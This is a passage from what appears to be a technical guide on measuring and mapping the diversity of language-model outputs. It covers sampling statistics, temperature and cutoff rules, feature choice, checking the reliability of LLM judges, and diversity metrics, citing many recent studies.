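This works because each output can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other 199. If its kind appears only once in the sample, it would have been new. This is true of 30 of the 200 outputs, so the observed rate of new kinds after 199 draws is 15%, and one more draw changes the expected rate very little. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the estimate with an error bound that shrinks only with the square root of n, the number of draws, so halving the bound takes four times as many draws.

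A 15% chance of something new could come from one unseen kind or from hundreds. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a related formula for the number of unseen kinds:

f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)),

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. They use it to estimate how many useful pieces of instruction their search for better prompts has not yet found. If ten kinds in the example above appeared twice, the formula gives about 40 unseen kinds. The estimate tends to be too low, because a large number of very rare kinds would leave hardly any trace in the sample. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which asks how many theorems language models know, also uses counts of items that appeared three or more times, which makes it more reliable to predict what further queries would reveal.

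All these estimates depend on which outputs count as the same kind, so they are meaningful only alongside the rule for grouping outputs. Spangher and colleagues matched pieces of instruction by the words they shared. If only identical stories count as the same kind, nearly every story appears once and the unseen probability is close to 100%, but it may be close to zero if all stories about a lighthouse keeper count as one kind.

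A map needs a larger sample than a search for one kind of output, because it divides the sample among many cells. On a 20-by-20 grid, which has 400 cells, Smith and Whitehead's 10,000 levels would average 25 per cell, while 100 outputs would average 0.25. Even if all the cells were equally likely, 100 outputs would leave about 311 of them empty by chance. At an average of 25 per cell, an empty cell would be evidence that the cells are not equally likely, but counts of 20 and 30 would still be common by chance.

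Researchers with a small sample can use a coarser grid. On a five-by-five grid, 100 outputs would average four per cell. Morse and colleagues instead plotted each of their 100 clips as a separate point, which makes it obvious how little data there is for judging an area empty.

### Repeated draws are not new prompts

The calculations above assume independent draws from the distribution of interest. Repeated draws from a fixed prompt meet this assumption if the study is about that prompt. If the study is about a whole class of requests, such as all requests for medical advice, a second reply to the same prompt adds less information than a reply to a new one, because a model that misinterprets a prompt will probably do so again.

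Let m be the number of draws per prompt and ρ the correlation between replies to the same prompt. Treating all the replies as independent understates the variance of their average by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a tester draws 100 replies to each of ten prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is then 50.5, so the 1,000 replies estimate the average about as precisely as 20 replies to 20 different prompts.

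Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured this effect on 99 programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompt templates. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, which gives a factor of about 4. Error bars computed as if every run were independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The same error bars were about twice as wide as necessary for performance on those 99 problems alone, because they included the differences between problems as noise.

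More repetition would have helped little. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs, either always passing or always failing. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited runs would narrow the error bars for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. If new problems cost nothing to write, the best plan is to run each one once. Otherwise, the best number of runs per problem on their benchmark was about

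0.53 × √(cost of a new problem / cost of one run),

so five runs would be the right number if a new problem cost 88 times as much as a run. They recommend two or three runs in a pilot test, since a single run per problem cannot reveal the correlation.

These numbers come from a task with definite right answers and a low temperature of 0.3. Replies to open-ended prompts at higher temperatures may be less alike, which would make repetition more valuable. Haase and colleagues' results for originality and number of ideas suggest that the correlation also depends on the feature being measured.

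The same problem can arise one level up, when the prompts come in groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studies benchmarks that draw all their problems from two to ten sources, such as particular competitions or textbooks. With so few sources, the usual corrected error bars tend to be too narrow, and the paper proposes using earlier results to estimate how much the sources differ. Similarly, 200 prompts that one person wrote may share habits of phrasing that users' prompts lack.

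Zero failures in 300 replies to one prompt therefore bounds the failure rate for that prompt only. To apply the 1% bound to a class of requests, a tester should draw 300 prompts at random from that class and take one reply to each. Good–Turing estimates also apply only to the prompts sampled. After 1,000 replies to ten prompts, further replies to those prompts may rarely show anything new, but an eleventh prompt could still produce something entirely new.

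### How far temperature restores variety

If a model keeps giving the same few answers, an obvious response is to raise the temperature. Developers often add a cutoff rule to keep out nonsense. At each step, top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the top one.

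In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and found that these rules recover only part of the missing variety. Their first explanation is that models do not reliably rank good tokens above bad ones. In one test, they had Qwen3.5-35B begin a story with "In", forced it to continue with tokens from different ranks, and had an LLM judge grade the results. The token ranked 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", led to a story that scored 10 out of 10. The token ranked 508th, a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, led to one that scored 5. Any cutoff low enough to allow "Eco-Station" would also allow the Chinese word.

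Losses of this kind compound over the length of a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, about 12% of the good texts can still be generated.

The other explanation is that probabilities fall too steeply from the top token down. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models to name a random US state, a task with a known list of right answers. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so a sampling rule given the number of valid tokens at each step could produce all the states about equally often. Ordinary cutoff rules, which lack that information, did worse. Raising the temperature alone gave invalid answers a large share of the probability before the states became equally likely. Even recent commercial models have this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it nearly always chose from a handful, most often Valparaíso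 in Chile.

They also prove a limit for an idealised model in which all valid tokens rank above all invalid ones and each token is less likely than the one above it by a constant factor. They define diversity as the effective number of equally likely valid answers, divided by the number of valid answers that exist. As the required share of valid outputs approaches 100%, the upper limit on diversity approaches 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid choice. With ten such steps, this is about one thousandth. Real models don't follow the idealised pattern exactly, but in tests with random digits, the trade-off between validity and diversity also worsened as the sequences grew longer.

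To estimate how much variety the cutoff rules were losing, the researchers built a filter that used the judge's verdicts to choose the first two tokens, then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40 with this filter, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and temperature alone. Each method used its best settings among those that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because results varied a good deal and the judge's verdicts matched human labels only 81% of the time. But the gaps suggest that the models could have written good, different texts that the usual rules rarely produced.

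Training seems to affect the diversity of a model's output more than temperature does. Thennal D K and Hatzel gave an automated judge a story and two candidates, and asked which candidate was closer to the story. They tested three successive training stages of OLMo, an open model. At the earliest stage, the judge chose another story by the same model 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, and 77% of the time at 1.0. Temperature made little difference at the two later stages, which followed training on preferences between answers, and top-p had no consistent effect at any stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, while also changing top-p, reduced one measure of diversity by 11%, while training a base model to reason step by step reduced it by 62%.

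Very high temperatures can be counterproductive. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that the meaning of models' replies within a conversation generally varied most at intermediate temperatures, and that a temperature of 2 produced fragmented text. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 gave OLMo's output the same entropy as its training data but did not reproduce the data's distribution.

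More encouragingly, *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that higher temperatures increased diversity, although having the model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 worked as well as English at 2.0. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) introduces a cutoff rule that improved both quality and diversity at low and high temperatures. Neither result contradicts Banayeeanzade and colleagues. Their argument implies that no cutoff rule can recover all the missing variety, but it allows one rule to be better than another.

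To map what users receive, it makes sense to use the settings they get, which is why Haase and colleagues kept each provider's defaults. Other temperatures need separate maps, just as Smith and Whitehead drew a new plot for each change to Launchpad's settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that more prompts and more draws reduce the random error in a result, but that no number of draws at one temperature can show what would happen at another.

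## Choosing features and drawing the map

Once a tester has a sample of replies, they need to decide what to measure in each one. Five kinds of feature are in common use:

| Kind of feature | Cost per text | How readable | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and word lists | Almost nothing | Very | Missing the same meaning in other words |
| LLM judge labels | At least one model call | Very, if the definition is clear | Using a different definition from the tester's |
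| Principal components of embeddings | One embedding | Hardly | Mixing several properties, often including length |
| Clusters of embeddings | One embedding | Fairly, once someone has described them | Sorting by topic when the tester cares about style |
| Sparse autoencoder features | One pass through a large model | Fairly, if the label is right | Responding to something the label doesn't describe |

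### From word counts to clusters

Software can count sentences, or appearances of a name such as Elara, with very little computation, and anyone can check the result. Word lists are less reliable for detecting meaning. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases, such as "I cannot", for detecting refusals in 200 replies. Human annotators had labelled 94 of the replies as refusals. The list found 53 of these and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. It also flagged four replies that were not refusals. A map based on this list would show a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of the real 47%.

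Word lists often cannot score short texts, because many contain none of the listed words. In two tests in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026), word lists could score only 32.4% and 9.7% of the texts. Lists also ignore context. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) notes that LIWC, a set of word lists popular in psychology, cannot determine what a "not" applies to. The name of a score can also mislead. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), AI-generated texts often scored above 90 on LIWC's "Authenticity" scale while human texts had more moderate scores, which would mean the models were more sincere than the people if the name were taken literally.

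An LLM judge can recognise an indirect refusal, and judging is no longer expensive. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) reports 5,757 judge calls costing $2.71 in total. But a judge can easily measure the wrong thing. The judge in that paper counted it as a hallucination when an AI agent correctly reported a teammate's mistake.

Embeddings need neither a word list nor a definition, but they represent each text as hundreds of numbers, which are hard to interpret. Principal component analysis, which Hervé and colleagues used for *Minecraft* villages, condenses these numbers into a few combinations, starting with the one that varies most across the texts. Plotting the first two gives a map without anyone choosing a feature.

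A map drawn from the first two principal components can leave out nearly all the variance in the embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, analysed political comments on Reddit with two embedding models trained to compare sentences. The first component held 3–4% of the variance. The second cannot hold more than the first, so a plot of both would show at most 8%.

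The map may also reflect text length. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to their first ten words and, separately, to their first 150. With DeBERTa, a model not trained to compare sentences, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 for the shorter versions to 0.968 for the longer ones. Of the two sentence models, BGE showed a larger rise, from 0.452 to 0.612, and mpnet stayed nearly level.

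An effect of this size can create a false finding. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained. A tester can make the same replacement with the texts on a map, or draw separate maps for short, medium and long texts.

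Someone then has to work out what each component measures. *The Language of Approval* (2025) gives an LLM the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts and asks for three possible interpretations, with quotations from both groups. A component can also reflect the embedding space more than the particular texts. In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), this made the first component the same for four very different books, including *War and Peace* and *On the Origin of Species*.

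Clustering turns embeddings into categories. In k-means, a common method, the tester picks a number k and the software places k centres among the texts. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Because the tester picks k, finding seven clusters is not evidence that a model writes seven kinds of story.

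Clusters of embeddings tend to follow topic. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If documents are mixtures of topics, each topic has its own centre in the embedding space, and a document lies between the centres of the topics it mixes. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw this when they clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. The clusters separated problems about time, money and counting objects, even when the researchers instructed an embedding model to focus on reasoning style.

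They also tested their cluster descriptions by giving an LLM only the descriptions and asking it to assign each solution to a cluster. With ordinary embeddings, the LLM correctly assigned 94% of the solutions in the money cluster, but only 42% of those in the cluster about time and speed. Someone relying on that second description would have a poor idea of what the cluster contained.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

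A language model converts each token it reads into a long list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is a feature, and its size shows how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to bring x̂ close to x while keeping most of f at zero, typically over 99% of it. Since only a few features can be active for each token, they tend to specialise. One might respond to mentions of dogs and another to misspellings.

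Jiang, Sun and colleagues used such features to describe whole documents. They fed each document to Llama 3.3 70B, which need not be the model that wrote it, and recorded the highest value each feature reached on any token. An LLM had already labelled about 61,500 of the features from examples of text that activated them, so one pass through the model checks a document for tens of thousands of properties that nobody had to specify in advance.

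This can reveal unexpected habits. When they compared Grok-4 with nine other models, it clarified ambiguous questions more often, by about 20 percentage points according to a judge. Finding differences this way cost between an eighth and a half as much as having LLMs do the whole comparison. They also used the features to group the maths solutions by style. When they kept only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", the clusters separated solutions that used "first" and "then" from those that used "so" and "since".

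Feature labels are the weak point. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers examined an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Each diagnosed about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Only an estimated 45–51% of the features had accurate explanations, and most of the others responded to text with no discernible pattern. These percentages are rough, because the classifier's judgments often disagreed with a later reference set. But automatic quality scores were worse than the classifier at identifying the patternless features, 58% of which scored as well explained.

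Kim and colleagues describe a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked sensible by itself, but someone who used the first to count words beginning with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

Retraining the autoencoder may also make features disappear. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) repeated the training on GPT-2 from different random starting points. About 27 of 50 randomly chosen features had no close match in another run, compared with 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. They traced the higher figure to a single direction that dominates the activations. When they removed that direction before training, most of the top features recurred.

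Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms and individually have little effect. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's result, since the problem they found mainly affects the very top of the ranking. Before using a feature as an axis, a tester should read some texts that score high on it and some that score zero, and check that a second autoencoder has a similar feature.

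### Choosing two features that work together

Eighteen candidate features form 153 possible pairs, and some make much better maps than others. Withington and Tokarchuk proposed three criteria for ranking the pairs, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

1. Good outputs should be spread evenly over the plot. The researchers divide the plot into a 20-by-20 grid, average the quality of the levels in each cell, and then average over the grid. The score is low if the good levels crowd into a few cells.
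2. The two features should be uncorrelated. The score is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the outputs on one feature predicts their order on the other.
3. The pair should leave little variety in other features unaccounted for. For each remaining candidate c, they take the stronger of its correlations with the plotted features a and b, and then average over all n − 2 remaining candidates:

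(1/(n − 2)) Σ max(|ρ(a, c)|, |ρ(b, c)|).

They tested the criteria on 9,015 Mario levels, 9,000 from nine generators and 15 from the original game. Quality was the share of a level that an automatic player could complete. The best pair by average rank was density (the number of places Mario can stand, divided by the level's length) and the player's average height. This pair scored 0.496 for spread, 0.985 for lack of correlation and 0.551 for covering other features. The worst pair was the number of solid tiles and the number of times solid tiles touch, which measure nearly the same thing.

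Withington and Tokarchuk found the nine generators easier to tell apart on the best plot than on the worst, but this was their own impression. They did not test whether other readers would learn more from a highly ranked plot. The criteria also conflict. The pair of features with the lowest correlation came last of all 153 pairs for spread, because one level had so many enemies that the automatic player bounced along on top of them. The longest jump in that level lasted 148 frames, while no jump in any other level exceeded 62, so all the other levels were squeezed into fewer than half of the plot's columns.

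The third criterion deals with a problem that is easy to miss. Suppose a model writes these four stories:

| Story | Words | Dialogue | Sad words | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10% | 1% | Happy |
| B | 200 | 60% | 2% | Happy |
| C | 900 | 10% | 2% | Happy |
| D | 900 | 60% | 1% | Happy |

On a plot of length against dialogue, the four stories occupy all four corners, so the model's output looks varied even though every story ends happily. Suppose that among stories in general, those with unhappy endings contain more sad words, up to 10% of the text. On a plot of length against sad words, all four stories would lie along the bottom edge, and their sameness would be obvious. Finding the correlation between sad words and endings requires a broader pool of stories, because these four all end the same way. Withington and Tokarchuk pooled nine generators for a similar reason. For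 text, the pool could combine the output of several models with human writing.

The second criterion carries over to text easily. Word count and sentence count make a poor pair, and so do word count and an embedding component that mostly reflects length. But Spearman's correlation can miss curved relationships, so the plot is worth checking too.

The first criterion depends on the purpose of the map. For a writer who wants varied stories, coherent outputs that follow the prompt should be possible everywhere on the map. But a tester looking for failures wants features that gather the bad outputs into a few cells, and there are automatic methods for finding such features.

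The third criterion depends on the list of candidates. If the list includes five measures of length, a pair that contains length will score well without accounting for much variety. A tester should remove near-duplicates first. If one property matters most, such as whether advice is safe, the tester should simply plot it.

In the top-five lists of Mario feature pairs, 15 of the 20 places went to pairs that combined a feature of the level's layout with one from the automatic player's run. Chance would give about 11. Some pairs appear in more than one list, so the 20 places are not all different pairs. The equivalent for text might be to pair a feature that software can count with one that a judge has to assess.

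### Checking an LLM judge

To find out whether a judge can be trusted, people need to label some of the same outputs. The share of labels that match is a misleading measure when one label is much more common than the others. If a judge and a person each call 95% of replies safe, but choose them at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

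In this example κ is 0, and perfect agreement would give 1.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six LLM judges using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows more than two raters. The judges answered six yes/no questions about each reply. One group of replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, and the other responded to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. These are the results for English, with raw agreement in brackets:

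| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the reply helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

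The judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more often than chance would predict, partly because of a problem with the definition of "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all. The judges were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may agree more often. But even a capable judge has to guess what "safe" means if the tester doesn't define it.

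A judge can also be consistent without being right. In the same study, GPT-4o-Mini gave every advice reply the same safety label in all six languages tested, which makes the label useless as an axis because it has only one value. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) ran an LLM annotator five times and got almost identical scores, but stresses that this did not establish what the scores measured.

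Each judged feature needs its own check, because an average over all the features would hide the weak ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label how models refuse harmful requests, and compared its labels with human labels on 100 replies. Kappa was 0.93 for whether a refusal included an apology, but only 0.55 for whether it began with an explanation, even though raw agreement on explanations was 96%.

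Agreement between two human annotators shows how much agreement to expect from an LLM judge. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge matched a human annotator with a kappa of 0.52, and two annotators matched each other with 0.54. A better judge would not help much there, because the categories are hard to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.76, which is a firmer basis for a map. A second LLM is not a good substitute for the human annotators because, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns, it may share the first one's failings.

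If only 2% of replies have some property, a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them, so a tester should take some replies from every part of the map. Even a good judge can greatly overstate how common a rare property is. If it mislabels 5% of replies in each direction, it will report a property present in 2% of replies as present in 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of those labels will be wrong. The same errors will put replies in cells that should be empty.

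Finally, it helps to know whether the judge's errors change the conclusion. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of AI-written citations, a person re-labeled 521 items. The judge overused one of its three labels, but replacing its labels with the human ones changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. If several judge decisions are combined into one label, the combined label is the one to check. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of the individual decisions could be correct even if the way they are combined is wrong.

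### Drawing text as a graph

Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use language models and found that they often talked about the "distribution" or "diversity" of outputs but had no shared unit for measuring either. Most read the outputs, often five to ten at a time, and formed an impression. One had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times, looking for rare behaviour.

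In response, they built GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as overlapping paths. It first turns each output into a chain of words. It then merges words from different outputs if they are similar enough in meaning and position, using the score

similarity − (difference in position)/20.

By default, two words merge if their score is above 0.5. Words with a similarity of 0.8 would merge if they were three places apart (a score of 0.65), but not if they were ten places apart (0.3). Very common words get their similarity from the words on either side.

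Larger words on GROVE's graph appear in more outputs. If "Elara was a botanist" and "Finn was a pilot" merge at "was a", a reader might trace the sentence "Elara was a pilot", which the model never wrote. GROVE therefore draws each output as its own continuous line and keeps the original texts in a list beside the graph.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies, in which participants played game designers testing prompts for monsters and places:

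| Task | Participants | Included in comparison | More accurate display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Find differences between two prompts, 20 outputs each | 40 | 40 | List | 10 points |

The comparisons leave out people who ran out of time on one of the displays. The diversity task always counted the set generated at the higher temperature as the correct answer, but the temperatures differed by only 0.1, so that set may not always have been the more varied one. The results are still consistent with using the graph for an overall impression and the list for details. Most participants liked the idea of having both, but the studies did not test them together.

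The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure. It showed at a glance that one-sentence summaries of the Obama and Trump presidencies began with the same phrase, while those of the Taft presidency varied more. But a graph of stories about Seattle was too tangled to read. Adding outputs makes the graph harder to read, whereas it makes a histogram smoother. A tester could therefore use a graph of a few dozen outputs to notice a repeated name or phrase, then count how often it appears in a sample of thousands.

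### Reading an empty cell

A cell on the map may be empty because no text could fill it. For example, on a plot of word count against number of different words, no 50-word text can contain 80 different words. In less obvious cases, the best check is to find or write a text that seems to belong in the cell and score it the same way as the others. If it lands there, the cell can be filled. If it lands elsewhere, the feature may be faulty, as with a judge that never awards the top grade. Failing to find an example proves little, since even for Mario levels nobody knows the full range of what is possible.

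A small sample may also leave some cells empty by chance. Someone who notices a gap after drawing the map should take a new sample before interpreting the gap. If the cell is still empty after n new draws, the usual limit of about 3/n applies to its rate.

The model may instead have refused. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%, and a filter blocked another 2% before the model wrote anything. Leaving out refusals makes it look as if nobody asked for that kind of text, but plotting them with the other outputs puts them in the wrong place, because a refusal to write a violent story is a short, calm text. It is better to log every request and count refusals and blocked requests separately.

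Partial refusals are the hardest to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), human annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. If none of the prompts asked for the missing kind of text, the tester can ask for it directly and see whether the model declines.

The same request helps test the last possibility, that the model can write such a text but rarely does. For example, a model that always names Zeus when asked for a Greek god can probably write about Hestia if the request mentions her. If the model succeeds, a different prompt may fill the gap, but if it tries and fails, it may lack the ability.

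Some models provide token probabilities, which allow a more direct check for short answers. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "Hestia" gives the chance of that exact answer, even if it never appears in the sample. This is less useful for stories, because a cell can contain an enormous number of texts, and the probability of any one is only a lower limit on the cell's total.

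## Measuring variety when there is no reference

A map shows where outputs fall, but someone comparing ten models usually wants a number too. Without human texts as a reference, they have to compute it by comparing the outputs with one another. There are several ways to do this, and they often give conflicting results.

### From shared phrases to counted kinds

The cheapest measures count word sequences. Over all the outputs together,

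distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences).

"Elara was a botanist" and "Elara was a pilot" together contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct, so their distinct-2 score is 4/6, or 0.67. Common phrases recur more in larger samples, which lowers the score, so scores are comparable only between samples of similar size.

Self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps with the others. It adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation. If pₖ is the share of an output's k-word sequences that also occur in other outputs, its score is

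b × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼,

where b is a penalty for very short outputs. Self-BLEU is the average over all outputs, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for exact copies. Neither distinct-n nor Self-BLEU detects the same idea in different words.

Embeddings are better at that. The average distance between n outputs is

(2/(n(n − 1))) Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

summed over all pairs. Here cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. But this average does not show how many kinds of output there are. Suppose eight outputs are four copies each of two unrelated texts. Of the 28 pairs, 16 have a distance of 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.57. Eight different texts, each 0.57 from all the others, have the same average.

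*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduces a measure that separates these cases. It starts with a table K of the similarities between all n outputs and takes the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, the result can be read as an effective number of different outputs, from 1 if all are identical to n if all n are completely dissimilar. It is 2 for the two repeated texts and 5.3 for the eight different ones. But it depends on which texts the embedding model represents as similar.

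The remaining approach is to sort outputs into kinds and count them. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two replies as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Their measure is

distinctₖ = number of kinds among k replies.

Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one kind of reply. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of replies to train a classifier to judge whether two replies are the same kind, and it matched human labels on 79% of a further 100 pairs. They then drew ten replies per prompt from each of 20 models. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 kinds per prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while the tiny Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74. Much of Llama's variety was of little use, though. On a second score out of ten, which also takes quality into account, it got 2.81 and GPT-4o got 3.27.

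A simple count ignores balance. Nine replies of one kind and one of another count as two kinds, just as five of each would.

### Scoring a group of eight

GroupEval, which Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, introduced, takes account of both balance and unusable text. An LLM judge reads a group of outputs, rejects any that are empty or garbled, and sorts the rest into kinds that differ in topic, purpose, genre or structure. Paraphrases and swapped names do not count as new kinds. For a group of n outputs, of which V are valid, the diversity score is

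10 × (V/n) × (−Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log n,

where pₖ is the share of the valid outputs that belong to kind k. Dividing by log n, the highest possible entropy, keeps the score between 0 and 10. With eight outputs and logarithms to base 2, log n is 3. In this table each letter is a kind and × is an invalid output:

| Group | V/n | Shares of valid outputs | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
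| AAAAAAAB | 1 | 7/8, 1/8 | 0.544 | 10 × 0.544/3 = 1.81 |
| AAAABBBB | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 |
| ABCDEFGH | 1 | 1/8 each | 3 | 10 × 3/3 = 10 |
| ABCD×××× | 1/2 | 1/4 each | 2 | 10 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 3.33 |

The entropy for AAAAAAAB is 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8, or 0.169 + 0.375.

AAAABBBB and ABCD×××× have the same diversity score, although the first generator reliably produces two kinds of text, while the second produces four kinds but half its outputs are invalid. Amin and colleagues therefore report a separate quality score, in which invalid outputs count as zero. Small groups also make it hard to distinguish between highly varied generators. Eight draws from 1,000 equally common kinds contain a repeat only about 3% of the time, so a generator with 1,000 kinds and one with a million would both have diversity scores close to 10.

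GroupEval's diversity score can rise when a simpler measure of variety falls. Amin and colleagues changed the sampling settings of a diffusion model, mainly by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9. With 16 refinement steps, the GroupEval diversity score rose from 6.00 to 7.57, even though average word entropy within each text fell from 5.79 to 5.35, which would normally suggest less variety. The share of invalid outputs halved, and the valid ones covered more kinds. Across five judges and four step counts, diversity rose in 16 of 20 comparisons.

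### Nonsense with good scores

Franca and Tong built generators to exploit weaknesses in the usual measures. One of them, Periodic-400, cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and writes the same text every time. Its within-text word entropy was 5.93, the highest in the benchmark, compared with 5.48 for real web text. Self-BLEU detected the repetition, with a score of 1.000.

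Another nonsense generator, Mirror, passed both the Self-BLEU and word entropy tests. It fills the first half of a text with random draws from the 5,000 most common tokens, then repeats that half. Because the texts differ from one another, Self-BLEU was 0.053, almost the same as for real text. Word entropy was 5.20, within the range of the trained models. However, three of the four LLM judges ranked all the nonsense generators below every trained model. A quality judge is therefore useful alongside a variety measure, but it can't replace one.

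Mirror is an extreme case, but the measures also disagree with people about ordinary text. Three studies checked this, each with a different task. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, asked four people whether 20 pairs of story segments had similar plots. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had 11 people label 105 pairs of replies as the same or meaningfully different. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected ratings of how similar 90 pairs of replies were in meaning. These are the rank correlations with the human judgments:

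| Measure | Xu and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Whole-text embeddings | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| A closer comparison | 0.85 (GPT-4 as judge) | 0.94 (Claude 4 Sonnet as judge) | 0.61 (embeddings of single sentences) |

Embedding similarity did better than word overlap in two of the studies and worse in the third, so neither is a safe default. Qiu and colleagues also asked about form, such as length and the use of lists. Form affected how similar people found two replies overall, but embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form.

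### How repetitive current models are

The best-known evidence of repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and drew 50 replies to each from 25 models at a temperature of 1.0. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

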